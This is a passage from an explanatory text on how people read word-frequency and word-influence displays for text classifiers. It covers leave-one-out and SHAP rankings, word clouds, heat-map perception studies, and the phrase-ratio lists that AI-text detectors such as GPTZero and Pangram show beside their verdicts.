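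Setting a minimum count is a cruder way to stop rare words from dominating an average. Foster and Ødegaard (2026) do this in *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices Using Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Their model reads a used-car listing and recommends a reserve price, the lowest price at which the car should sell. This makes it a regression model rather than a classifier, but leave-one-out works the same way. They deleted words from 512 listings and averaged the change in the recommended price for each of the 971 words that occurred in at least 20 of those listings.

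| Word | Mean influence on the price | Listings with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | −18.3% | 106 |
| blemishes | −5.3% | 58 |
| corrosion | −4.7% | 45 |
| twin-turbocharged | +6.9% | 33 |
| 2022 | +7.5% | 182 |
| 911 | +7.6% | 42 |

Printing the number of listings beside each mean shows that "2022" and "911" have nearly equal influence per listing, but that "2022" affects over four times as many listings. The table doesn't show how much a word's influence varies between listings. The minimum count also hides every word below it, however strong. In the spam filter, a minimum of 20 messages would keep "lottery", the word with the highest average, but a minimum of 25 would remove it.

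As with the four-word message, the leave-one-out scores don't add up to the output. For one Porsche listing, the scores of the individual word pieces totaled $127,827, far more than the recommended price.

### Counting how often a word reaches the top

Another approach counts how often a word is among the most influential in its text, regardless of its exact score. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied it to LayoutLMv3, a transformer that reads the text, layout and image of scanned documents. They selected the 1% of words with the largest attributions in each document, then counted how often each word was selected for each class.

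Stop words dominated the results in every dataset. Saifullah and colleagues accept that some may be useful cues, but think stop words may dominate uniformly across classes largely because they are so common. Chance would produce the same pattern. If "the" made up 5% of the words and the top places were filled by picking words from the texts at random, "the" would take about 5% of the places, probably more than any other word.

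Some of the frequent words were more informative, such as "Dear" and "Mr." for letters, and "University" and "Vol." for scientific publications. "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" came up in several unrelated classes of a dataset drawn from tobacco industry files. The study suggests that the model may be relying on peculiarities of the dataset, but "tobacco" is common in those files, so the counts alone are weak evidence. Dividing each count by the number of documents containing the word would help to distinguish words the model relies on from words that are merely common. A word that reaches the top 1% in 30 of the 40 documents containing it is more likely to reflect such reliance than one that does so in 300 of 3,000.

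Okeson and colleagues compared a similar count with SHAP's default ranking, using a model that predicted from census data whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute Shapley value, at 0.73, but was among the three most influential features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were among the top three for 34%. A few very large scores had raised the mean for capital gain.

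They also ranked features by the range of their scores and by a "typical range", from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out extreme cases. The typical range works poorly for words. "Lottery" occurs in about 1% of the spam filter's messages and scores 0 in the rest, so both percentiles are 0 and its typical range is 0. Its full range is 3.00, the largest of any word in the example.

Seven developers saw the default ranking first and then all four rankings together. Five of them discussed looking for features on which the rankings disagreed, and one traced capital gain's high rank to outliers. The default chart had encouraged overconfidence, and the extra charts made participants less certain about what the model had learned, as the researchers had hoped. Participants also worried about how long the comparison would take. The study had few participants, and all of them saw the charts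 in the same order, so it can suggest how developers use several rankings but can't measure how much the extra rankings help.

### Showing frequency and influence together

A display can show the two quantities separately instead of combining them. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, drew word clouds for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. A word's size shows how often it occurs in the questions and answers, and its colour shows its average Shapley value for the correct answer, with blue for positive and red for negative. For the stronger models, common words tended to have positive values, although "video" was sometimes negative. Words tied to a dataset's subject, such as "cylinder" and "cube", had high values. Pollard and Wray saw no obvious preference for nouns or verbs.

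In a cloud like this, a reader can recognise a common word with little average influence, which neither a plain word cloud nor a ranking by sum would show. For the spam filter, "the" would be huge and colourless, "meeting" fairly small in the colour for normal mail, and "lottery" tiny in the strongest spam colour. The strongest word would therefore be the easiest to miss, even without the errors people make in judging font size. The colours of small words are also based on little evidence. Each cloud in the video study covers only 50 or 60 questions, so a rare word's average may come from one or two occurrences. A pale colour can mean either that a word has little effect or that its positive and negative effects cancel out.

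A scatter plot would make both quantities easier to read. The horizontal axis shows how many texts contain a word, on a logarithmic scale so that rare words don't crowd together, and the vertical axis shows the word's mean signed influence in those texts. In the spam filter's plot, "the" (1,900 messages) is far to the right and "umbrella" (20 messages) is on the left, both on the zero line. "Lottery" is at the upper left, with 21 messages and a mean influence of 3.00. "Invoice" is above the zero line, with 250 messages and a mean influence of 1.39, and "meeting" is below it, with 360 messages and −1.61.

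The plot also shows the other rankings. Reading from top to bottom gives the order by average, and reading from right to left gives the order by frequency. If a word always pushes in the same direction, its sum is its horizontal position multiplied by its distance from the zero line, so a word in 300 texts with a mean of 1 has the same sum as a word in 100 texts with a mean of 3. A vertical bar through each point can show how much the word's influence varies. For "amazing", the point would be at 1.60 and the bar would run from −2.08 to 2.67, showing that the word sometimes counts against a positive review. Words found in only a few texts can appear in grey, so that a reader sees both the high average and how few texts support it.

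## Phrase-frequency lists in detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text is a text classifier whose classes are "human" and "AI", sometimes with a third class for mixed texts. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) imagine a professor who accuses a student of cheating because a detector returned "95% AI" for the student's essay. She can't defend the accusation at a hearing because she has only that number. GPTZero and Pangram, two companies that sell detectors, can also highlight phrases that are much more common in AI text than in human text and show how many times more common each one is. These highlights show phrase frequency, although they appear where a reader would expect the reasons for the verdict.

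### Phrases, patterns and their ratios

GPTZero's AI Vocabulary tool looks for phrases that AI uses at least two to three times as often as people do. The company's *Discover the most common AI vocabulary words*, updated in December 2026, ranks 50 words and phrases by how often they appear in AI documents compared with human ones, using 3.3 million texts. The ratios in the top 50 run from 10 to more than 200. For example, Chen reports in *10 Phrases Most Overused by AI*, the company's launch announcement, that "play a significant role in shaping" appears 182 times more often in AI text, "today's fast-paced world" 107 times, "showcasing" 20 times and "tragically" 11 times.

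GPTZero separates this list from its verdict. Chen notes that a marked phrase doesn't necessarily mean AI wrote the text, and the company adds that someone could write a whole text unaided, get a human score, and still find listed phrases in it. For the phrase with the ratio of 182, Chen compares "AI-classified texts" with similar human ones, but it is unclear whether GPTZero's own detector supplied those labels. If it did, the ratio partly reflects the detector's past verdicts, though it still doesn't show whether the phrase caused them.

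In 2026 GPTZero added AI Patterns, which marks whole sentences. Thomas's *Introducing AI Patterns* lists ten patterns, including "Everything in Threes", "Phantom Experts" (claims credited to unnamed authorities) and "Not just X, but Y". The company took its first set of patterns from Wikipedia's guide to spotting AI writing. It then counted each pattern in human documents and in AI documents paired with them, and calculated the ratio between the two counts. Pairing the documents makes it less likely that the ratio reflects a difference in subject matter.

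Thomas says a pattern is "not proof of AI authorship" and can appear in documents that the detector classifies as human. But he introduces the feature by saying that users want to know how a result was reached, and he groups it with scans that show the signals contributing to an assessment. He doesn't say whether the detector uses the ten patterns. A reader could reasonably take them for the reasons behind the classification.

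Pangram's version is called AI Phrases. *Introducing Pangram's AI Phrases* (Masrour, 2025) explains that the company compares how often sequences of words appear in its collections of human and AI documents. Its ratios are far larger than GPTZero's. *Walking Through AI's Most Overused Phrases* (Masrour, 2025) gives ratios of 294,000 for "As an AI language model", 49,000 for "as a poignant" and 4,000 for "serves as a testament".

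At launch, Pangram searched a document for these phrases only after the detector had classified it as AI-written. Users would therefore see highlighted phrases only beside AI verdicts, even if human texts contained some of the same phrases. This alone could persuade them that the phrases produce the verdict. Masrour also describes the phrases as evidence that supports Pangram's verdict and helps users explain it to others.

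### How the detectors reach a verdict

GPTZero's early detector relied mainly on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and burstiness, a measure of how much perplexity varies over the document. According to Barlow's *How AI Content Detectors Work To Check For AI*, the company switched to deep learning in autumn 2023. GPTZero's description of its current technology mentions AI vocabulary only as one of the features users can view in the results.

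The company's technical report, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account. It describes a neural network trained on labelled texts, which estimates the probability that each document is human, AI or mixed and, separately, the probability that each sentence is AI. A last step adjusts the document's probabilities and changes low-confidence AI or mixed results to human, because false accusations can do serious harm. The report doesn't disclose the network's architecture or training settings. An outsider can submit an essay with and without "showcasing" and compare the scores, but can't inspect how the network handles the word.

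Pangram also uses a neural network, which it trains on pairs of texts, one written by a human and the other an AI imitation with the same length, tone and topic. Pangram says that visible AI mannerisms are one signal among hundreds of thousands. Roitman's *How does AI detection work?* outlines the usual steps of a neural classifier, none of which involves looking up a phrase in a list.

Pangram states in *Can you avoid AI detection through editing?* (2025) that it computes AI Phrases after the prediction and that its detector doesn't directly use them. It adds that changing or removing the phrases won't reduce the AI prediction. To demonstrate this, Pangram replaced the highlighted phrases in a GPT-5 essay about *Jurassic Park*, and the detector still classified the essay as AI-written with 99.9% confidence.

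The second claim is too strong. The same post says that the detector is sensitive to the frequency of certain words and phrases, so the network may well have learned from some of the phrases on the list. The demonstration can't rule this out, because a probability so close to 1 barely changes even when the log odds fall substantially. A fall in the log odds from 10 to 7, for example, would lower the probability only from 99.995% to 99.91%. The test shows that the detector didn't need those phrases to classify one essay as it did.

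GPTZero does have an influence display, called Deep Scan, which scores how each sentence's presence affects the probability that the whole document is AI-written. In one example, the detector classified a GPT-4 document as AI-written with high confidence, but Deep Scan showed that one sentence had lowered the probability. Adam and colleagues point out that the separate AI probability for each sentence doesn't show this effect. A sentence can look like AI writing on its own and still make little difference to the document's score.

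The researchers tested Deep Scan on 100 documents by removing between 5% and 50% of the sentences, starting with those it ranked highest, and the AI probability dropped. For comparison, they removed the sentences with the highest individual AI probabilities. A comparison with randomly chosen sentences would also have helped, since removing half of a document could change the score regardless of which sentences were removed. The researchers acknowledge that Deep Scan can't fully imitate how people edit and may not always find the most important sentences.

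Highlighting in GPTZero can show a phrase's frequency, a sentence's own probability or a sentence's influence on the document's verdict. Only Deep Scan shows influence, which is what the professor asked about.

### From a ratio to a probability

Suppose a teacher receives 1,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them, a base rate of 10%. One essay contains "showcasing", which has a ratio of 20. If the ratio compares the shares of essays containing the word, and these essays resemble the ones GPTZero counted, Bayes' rule gives

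odds that AI wrote the essay = (100 ÷ 900) × 20 = 2.2

which is a probability of 0.69. If 4% of the AI essays and 0.2% of the human ones contain the word, that is 4 AI essays and about 2 human ones. The teacher would be wrong about nearly a third of the students if she accused everyone who used it.

The probability depends heavily on the base rate. The same ratio gives a probability of 0.95 if AI wrote half of the essays, and 0.17 if it wrote 1% of them. A ratio also doesn't measure how often the phrase is useful. With the class rates above, 96 of the 100 AI essays don't contain "showcasing".

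Several listed phrases in one essay are stronger evidence of AI writing than one, but multiplying their ratios can greatly overstate that evidence. GPTZero's list for November 2024 included both "plays a crucial role in shaping", with a ratio of 178, and "crucial role in shaping", with a ratio of 171. Any sentence that contains the first phrase also contains the second, so multiplying the ratios would count the same words twice and raise the odds of AI writing by a factor of more than 30,000.

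Very large ratios also depend on few human texts. If 1% of AI texts contained "As an AI language model", a ratio of 294,000 would mean that about one human text in 29 million did. Pangram's collections hold tens of millions of documents, so perhaps one or two human texts would determine the ratio. The word "lottery" in the spam filter has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

The ratio of a phrase's frequency in AI-written text to its frequency in human writing doesn't measure its influence on a verdict, because a neural detector can respond to the same phrase differently in different essays. A teacher also can't treat the phrase as additional evidence for an AI verdict, because it was already part of the text the detector analyzed.

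### GPTZero's list as a classifier

Schmalz and Tack (2025), in *Can GPTZero's AI Vocabulary Distinguish Between LLM-Generated and Student-Written Essays?*, tested how well the listed phrases identify AI writing by themselves. They collected the lists that GPTZero published from October 2024 to March 2025, which contained 245 different terms. Their essays came from an existing dataset, with 1,000 each by students, ChatGPT and Claude.

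Only 98 of the 245 terms occurred in the 3,000 essays. Some of the others, such as "study sheds light on", belong to scientific writing. Others probably would not have matched any ordinary text. The January 2025 list includes "a serf reminder" and "finding a shed light", which look like versions of "serves as a reminder" and "findings shed light" mangled by a program. In the corrected list for November 2024, "provides valuable insights" has a ratio of 464 in one row and 86 in another.

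Schmalz and Tack trained naive Bayes classifiers with the listed terms as their only features. One version recorded whether each term was present, and the other counted its occurrences. For comparison, they trained the same two versions on all the individual words in the essays. They tested each classifier on one essay at a time after training it on all the others. The table gives the accuracies for the combined list and the full vocabulary.

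| Essays compared with the students' | List, presence | List, counts | Full vocabulary, presence | Full vocabulary, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.755 | 0.729 | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| Claude | 0.522 | 0.518 | 0.889 | 0.964 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.517 | 0.871 | 0.901 |

Accuracy ranged from 0.363 to 0.755 across all the lists. The lowest figure comes from the January list on the full set of 3,000 essays, where the classifier called nearly every essay human. A third of those essays were human, so calling them all human would have scored 0.333, and calling them all AI would have scored 0.667, higher than the accuracy of any list on that set.

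The best result, 0.755, came from a classifier that recorded which terms from the combined list appeared in each essay. It caught 588 of the 1,000 ChatGPT essays and wrongly flagged about 79 of the 1,000 student essays. Schmalz and Tack regard this as a fairly low rate of false accusations, because 88% of the flagged essays were AI-written. But half of the essays in that test were AI-written. At the teacher's base rate of 10%, the same classifier would flag about 59 AI essays and 71 human ones in every 1,000, so more than half of the flagged students would have done their own work.

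The list did little better than guessing on Claude's essays, but the classifier that counted every word separated them from the students' with an accuracy of 0.964, its best result on any set. Claude's vocabulary differed from the students' mostly in words that weren't on GPTZero's list. The full-vocabulary classifiers had an advantage because their words came from the essays in the test, and they might do worse on essays from another source.

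Schmalz and Tack also examined individual terms in the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's essays. The table shows six terms from the presence version. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a term in an AI essay with the odds of finding it in a student's.

| Term | GPTZero's ratio | Count in the ChatGPT set | Odds ratio in the essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| fostering | 9 | 236 | 11.9 |
| prioritize | 11 | 227 | 8.5 |
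| advancements | 9 | 189 | 3.9 |
| crucial role in shaping | 155 | 33 | 10.5 |
| indelible mark | 275 | 11 | 2.3 |
| provides valuable insights | 464 | 20 | 1.3 |

"Fostering" was last on GPTZero's October list, but in these essays it was the most common of the listed terms and a strong sign of AI writing. The phrases with the highest ratios hardly occurred, which also makes their odds ratios unreliable. A term's rank on the combined list had almost no correlation with its use in the ChatGPT essays (−0.095).

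Schmalz and Tack rank terms by log probability and call this value a term's contribution to the decision. But a term's log probability within the AI class depends only on how common it is in that class, so they are ranking terms by frequency. In a naive Bayes classifier that records presence and absence, adding a term to an essay multiplies the odds that the essay is AI-written by the term's odds ratio. Ranking their leading terms by odds ratio would move "crucial role in shaping" from ninth place to second and "advancements" from third to eleventh. They infer from the log probabilities that "fostering" did little to separate the two kinds of essay, although it has the highest odds ratio of the terms they rank.

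These experiments tested GPTZero's list, not its detector, so 0.755 is not an estimate of the detector's accuracy. The essays also came from older versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Adam and colleagues report that the detector was 99.8% accurate on a different set of 2,000 essays by people and newer models. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that the detector uses far more than the listed phrases.

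### Attribution methods applied to detectors

Researchers have also used attribution methods to show which words influenced a detector's verdict. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), most of this work aims to make detectors more transparent, and few studies use attribution scores to learn which signals detectors rely on. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) offers teachers highlighted words as additional evidence when they review a flagged essay. These words may help a teacher spot a bad reason for a verdict, but like the listed phrases, they are not new evidence about who wrote the essay.

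*NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a demonstration website that shows the strongest features on each side. Users can subtract these features' contributions from the detector's log odds to see whether a verdict depends on one fragile cue. However, this method assumes that the contributions are right and doesn't run the detector on an altered text.

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested whether such displays help people understand a detector. They applied LIME, SHAP (here a variant of Shapley values) and Anchors to three detectors, and recruited 36 students with a background in computer science, each of whom saw one method on one detector. The students studied some texts with the detector's verdicts and predicted its verdicts on new texts. They then saw explanations for the first texts and predicted the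 verdicts on the new texts again.

| Method | Correct before explanations | Correct after explanations | Rated helpfulness for predicting (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 2.84 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.51 |

The participants who saw LIME rated their explanations highest but got worse at predicting the detector's output. Theirs was the only statistically significant change. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may have mattered, since LIME showed ten words per text and SHAP scored every word, but the study's design doesn't separate the effects of length and method.

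Another reason may be that LIME's scores were poor, so participants who looked for a pattern in its words may have been learning from noise. When the researchers ran LIME repeatedly on the same text, the agreement between runs was only 0.136, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also built texts from a mixture of human and AI sentences and checked whether the top-ranked word came from a sentence that matched the detector's verdict. LIME's top word did so 55% of the time, compared with 57% for random scores and 69% for SHAP.

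Detectors are also difficult to test by deleting words. In texts that the detectors had classified correctly, masking the ten words SHAP ranked highest lowered accuracy by 50%, but masking ten random words lowered it by 51%. The texts were only 50 to 150 words long, and gaps may make a text look less like AI writing. If deleting a phrase lowers a detector's score, the cause could therefore be the damage to the sentence, so replacing the phrase with one that reads naturally is a better test.

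Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users, at least with the detectors they tested. Creo and Ranganath argue that explanations added after a verdict can easily be unfaithful. Their detector, TELL, is a language model trained to mark passages and write a reason for each one along with its verdict. TELL's explanations won an average of 72.3% of comparisons on qualities such as concreteness, plausibility and grounding in the text. These qualities are useful in a hearing, but they don't show that the verdict depended on the stated reasons.

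### How users read the lists

There is little direct evidence about how teachers and students read phrase lists. Copyleaks, another detector, renamed its "AI Insights" report "AI Phrases" in May 2025 without changing how the report worked. The old name could easily suggest that the report gave insight into the detector. Kron-Piatek (2025), an instructional designer at Canisius University, told staff that the new name made it easier to understand what the report measures, which is how likely a phrase is to appear in AI text compared with human text.

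Pangram reports that users commonly delete the highlighted phrases, hoping to change the verdict, and that many are confused when this doesn't work. The company gives no figures, and people trying to evade a detector may not be typical readers. These users have understandably mistaken a list of phrases common in AI text for a list of the reasons for the verdict.

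## How size, colour and neighbouring words change what readers see

Readers who know what a display measures can still misjudge the values it shows. Two words with the same score can look unequal in a heat map because one is longer, as can two words with the same count in a word cloud because one has taller letters.

### Ratings of coloured words

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that looked for such errors. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews. Every word had a red background, and the strength of the red supposedly showed how important the word was to a model that judges sentiment. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it was to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

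In fact the colours were random, and each participant saw different ones. Long words were therefore no more likely than short words to have strong colours. If long words still got higher ratings, the cause had to lie in how people read the display. No shade has a correct rating, so Schuff and colleagues didn't count mistakes. Instead they tested whether anything besides colour helped to predict the ratings, using a statistical model of the form

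perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant's own tendency

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, and the last term allows for people who rate everything high or everything low.

Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. The rise is probably because longer words have larger coloured boxes, but the fall is harder to explain.

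Participants also judged colours by comparison. A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence had stronger colours, even if its own shade was the same. One participant gave a word a 3 because its shade seemed to be the third darkest. Words in longer sentences also got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a long sentence shows a wider range of shades, which makes people reluctant to give top ratings when they don't know what the strongest possible colour looks like. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences, perhaps because people held back their highest ratings at first.

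Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings than nearly neutral words of the same colour. Participants seem to have based their ratings partly on which words they themselves would use to judge the review, though that wasn't what they were asked. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

This last effect is a problem for anyone checking whether a classifier relies on irrelevant cues. A reader may underrate a header word, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup example, even when the heat map shows it in a strong colour.

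### German sentences and real influence scores

The second study again used random colours, with German sentences and a supposed fact-checking program. Twenty-five people gave 3,750 ratings in total. Word length, sentence length and the order of the sentences again had significant effects, but the rank of a word's colour within its sentence did not.

Among the new effects, words in full capitals got ratings about one point higher than lower-case words, although this estimate is imprecise, and words with a capital first letter got ratings about a quarter of a point higher. Numbers and expressions of time such as "today" also got higher ratings, perhaps because people consider them important when checking facts.

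In the third study, the colours came from integrated gradients for a real sentiment classifier. Sixty people gave 9,000 ratings, a third for ordinary heat maps and the rest for two alternative displays. With the ordinary heat maps, word length and colour rank had significant effects on the ratings, while sentence length and order did not.

Word frequency, meaning how common a word is in a large collection of text, had no significant effect of its own in the two random-colour studies (p = 0.11 in English and 0.28 in German), but in both studies the effect of a word's length depended on its frequency. Frequency did have a significant effect with integrated gradients.

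### Which effects appear again

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the rating task with 150 English sentences from Wikipedia. They told participants that a program was deciding whether each sentence was a fact. In one experiment, 64 people saw random colours, and in the other, 36 people saw Shapley values from a neural language model. The table shows which factors other than colour had statistically significant effects on ratings in the five experiments.

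| Factor | Reviews, random colours | German, random colours | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random colours | Wikipedia, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of sentences | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Colour rank in the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
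| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |

Only word length had an effect every time. Jacovi and colleagues write that capital letters mattered in both experiments, but their p-value for Shapley values was 0.71, which is far from significant.

If readers systematically overrated or underrated common words, word frequency would affect how they read an influence display, even if its scores were perfectly accurate. The evidence for this is weak. Only one of the five experiments found a significant result for frequency, and because each experiment tested several factors, that result could easily be due to chance. Unlike random colours, real influence scores may also be related to word frequency, which would make it harder to separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of how common it is.

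### Neighbouring words

The Wikipedia experiments mainly tested whether the colour of one word changes how people see the word next to it. Jacovi and colleagues distinguished left neighbours from right neighbours, and neighbours in the same phrase from unrelated ones. They counted two words as a phrase if the words belonged to the same smallest grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, as in "ice hockey".

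With random colours, unrelated neighbours on either side produced a contrast effect. A word seemed less important beside a strongly coloured neighbour and more important beside a weakly coloured one. A left neighbour in the same phrase had the opposite effect, called assimilation, when the rated word had a medium shade. For example, a strongly coloured "ice" would make a medium-shaded "hockey" seem more important. A right neighbour in the same phrase had no significant effect.

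With Shapley values, only the right neighbour in the same phrase had a significant effect. It pulled the rating towards its own colour if the rated word had a weak colour, and pushed it away if the word had a medium one. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that these results differ from those with random colours because the Shapley values of neighbouring words are related.

They also suggest a psychological explanation for the random-colour results. People may take in a familiar phrase as a whole, which blends the colours of its words, but look at unrelated words one by one, which makes the colour differences stand out. That fits the effect of left neighbours in the first experiment but doesn't explain why right neighbours in the same phrase had no effect. Two of that experiment's three significant results were also close to the conventional threshold of 0.05, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049.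 The experiments are reasonable evidence that neighbouring colours can affect a rating, but a designer can't use them to predict the direction of the effect in a particular display.

If the contrast effect carries over to the spam filter, "invoice" would look weaker right after "lottery" than beside "the". The effect of "meeting" on its neighbours is harder to guess, because the heat map of the four-word message uses a second colour for evidence of normal mail, while these experiments used shades of a single colour to show importance.

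### Bar charts and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in their third study. Each participant saw 50 sentences as ordinary heat maps, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar for each word instead of a coloured background.

The colour correction relies on the statistical model from the first study. For each word, the model predicts how important the word will seem, given its colour, its length, its sentence and the other factors. A program then calculates

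bias = predicted importance of this word − predicted importance of a reference word with the same original colour

The program slightly weakens the word's colour if the bias is positive and strengthens it if the bias is negative. Changing one colour can alter the rank of every other word in the sentence, so the program goes through the sentence many times in smaller and smaller steps.

The bars removed the effect of word length, which makes sense because each bar is separate from the text and doesn't grow with the number of letters. They did not remove the effect of rank. Schuff and colleagues had expected them to, since each bar has a visible minimum and maximum and readers shouldn't need to compare it with the others.

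The corrected colours worked less well. They replaced the effect of word length with a different one that Schuff and colleagues consider equally distorting. They flattened the gradual change in ratings during the experiment, but this is weak evidence that they corrected it, because the change wasn't statistically significant with ordinary heat maps in the same study. Most of the other effects remained with both remedies.

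Overall, the corrected colours raised ratings by roughly 0.7 points compared with the ordinary heat map, and the bars lowered them by about 0.4. Neither shift is an error in itself, because there is no correct rating. The colour correction can also give two words with equal scores different colours, so readers can no longer look up a score in a colour key. The evidence for bars as a remedy is stronger, at least for word length.

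### Font size and the shape of words

Word clouds have a similar problem, because a long word takes up more space than a short word in the same font size. Alexander, Chang and colleagues, in *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, ran 12 experiments with 301 people to measure how much this matters. Participants saw a cloud with two highlighted words among 40 others and had to click the one in the larger font. That word was sometimes the longer or taller of the two and sometimes the shorter.

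The table shows how often people chose correctly when the font sizes differed by about 5%, such as 20 and 21 pixels. "Tall" words here contain letters like "h" and "g", which extend above or below letters like "a".

| Difference in shape | Correct when the larger font had the longer, taller or wider word | Correct when the smaller font had it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 8 letters, English words | 99% | 87% |
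| Tall or short letters, made-up words | 97% | 68% |
| Wide or narrow, same number of letters | 98% | 91% |
| More or fewer letters, same width | 98% | 98% |
| Wide or narrow, in padded boxes | 91% | 91% |

Longer words look larger, so readers of a frequency display will tend to see them as more frequent. When two made-up words had the same font size, people chose the longer one as larger 59% of the time and the taller one 67% of the time. The length bias appears to come from width rather than the number of letters, since it disappeared when words of different lengths had the same width.

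These errors mostly occur when words are close in size. With the English words of five and eight letters, accuracy in the harder condition rose from 87% to 99% when the size difference grew from 5% to 15%. The large effect of tall letters also comes from an extreme comparison, because only about 3% of English words have no tall or descending letters. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the biases are consistent but surprisingly small.

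The bias was stronger in a more natural task, finding the largest word in the whole cloud. At a 5% difference, people were right 89% of the time when the largest word was longer than its closest rivals, and 66% of the time when it was shorter.

The padded boxes in the last row of the table are a possible remedy. Each word sits in a coloured box whose height and width depend only on font size, with extra space around narrow words. This removed the effect of width, but Alexander and colleagues admit that the result is less attractive than an ordinary word cloud.

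In the spam filter's word cloud, "invoice", "meeting" and "lottery" differ too much in size for their letter shapes to change which looks larger. A reader might confuse the order of two words that occur in 200 and 210 messages, but that would rarely matter.

### Estimating counts from a word cloud

Readers can see that "invoice" is larger than "lottery" more easily than they can see that it is ten times as common. If font size is proportional to count, "invoice" is ten times as tall as "lottery" and, because the two words have the same number of letters, covers about 100 times the area. Readers who judge by area would greatly overestimate the difference. One remedy is to make area proportional to count.

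Maurits, Boers and Knevel tested this in *Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds* with 234 people, mostly rheumatologists, academic lawyers and epidemiologists. They made eight clouds of five Dutch words each, four scaled by font size and four by area. Participants learned that the middle word had a count of 60 and estimated the other four counts. Maurits and colleagues then fitted a line to each person's estimates for each cloud and calculated

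error = log₁₀(slope of the estimates against the true counts)

An error of 0 means the person judged the overall trend correctly. An error of 0.30 means the slope was twice as steep as it should have been, and −0.30 means it was half as steep.

The average error was 0.08 with font-size scaling and −0.46 with area scaling, which correspond to slopes of about 1.2 and 0.35. Scaling by area made the estimates much worse. In some clouds, the counts doubled at each step from 15 to 240, and the slopes for these clouds relate the logarithms of the counts. At the average errors for those clouds, people would read the true 16-fold difference as about 33-fold with font-size scaling and 2.4-fold with area scaling.

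The most difficult cloud suggests why. With area scaling and letters of equal width, the area of a word is proportional to the number of letters times the square of the letter height, so

letter height ∝ √(count ÷ number of letters)

In this cloud, the counts rose from 18 to 102 as word length rose from 2 to 10 letters. The count per letter was 9 for the smallest word and 10.2 for the largest, so their letter heights differed by only about 6%. The largest word covered more than five times the area of the smallest, yet 142 participants reported no difference in frequency. They were apparently judging letter height, which font-size scaling makes proportional to the count.

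Word length still had some influence with font-size scaling. The average error was 0.04 when all the words had five letters, and 0.13 when the more frequent words were also longer. The slopes were about 1.1 and 1.35 respectively, so the extra length made the frequent words look even more frequent.

People varied widely around these averages, and some were far off in one direction or the other. Maurits and colleagues conclude that word clouds are unsuitable for serious scientific communication. Their conclusion is compatible with the high accuracy that Alexander and colleagues found, because readers can choose the larger of two words without estimating how much larger it is.

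### Bars, circles and plain lists

Maurits and colleagues tested only one kind of chart, but Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017) compared several in *Taking Word Clouds Apart*. They showed 60 people displays of 24 words in which font size, colour strength, bar length or circle area represented each word's value. The words were arranged in columns or rows, or scattered as in a typical word cloud. Participants chose which of two marked words had the smaller value and estimated the proportion between the two values.

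Estimates were more accurate with bars and circles than with font size or colour strength. Scattered words gave the worst results of the three layouts, and bars in columns gave the best of all the combinations.

Bars were better for some purposes, but another 60 people found a given word about 1.2 seconds faster with font size or colour than with bars or circles. Much of this advantage came from words with large or medium values, which stand out when shown in large type or strong colour.

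In two further studies with 150 people each, participants matched a display to a topic or described the topics they noticed in it. The form of the display made little difference, and people who saw a plain list with no values described the topics about as well as the others. But participants mentioned a topic more often when its words had large values, so a word's size or colour can influence what people notice even when it doesn't improve their understanding.

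The evidence favours aligned bars over the font sizes of a word cloud or the shades of a heat map for comparing values. But a column of bars takes words out of their sentences, so a reader can't see that "not" came before "amazing". Schuff and colleagues kept that context by giving each word of the running text its own bar.

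## What people conclude about a classifier from a word display

A person can read every size and colour in a display correctly and still form a wrong mental model of the classifier, meaning a wrong working idea of how it decides. For example, they might correctly see in the word cloud of the spam class that "meeting" occurs three times as often as "lottery", and then wrongly expect "meeting" to push a message towards spam.

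The most direct way to study this step would be to show one group of people a frequency display and a similar group an influence display of the same classifier, then ask both groups to predict its output. None of the user studies described below did this. They compared classifiers with and without explanations, or compared different kinds of explanation, so their results are indirect evidence about how people confuse the two displays. The results do help to distinguish three errors: mistaking a word's frequency for its influence, assuming that an influential word is a sensible reason for a decision, and treating one decision as a general rule.

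### EluciDebug

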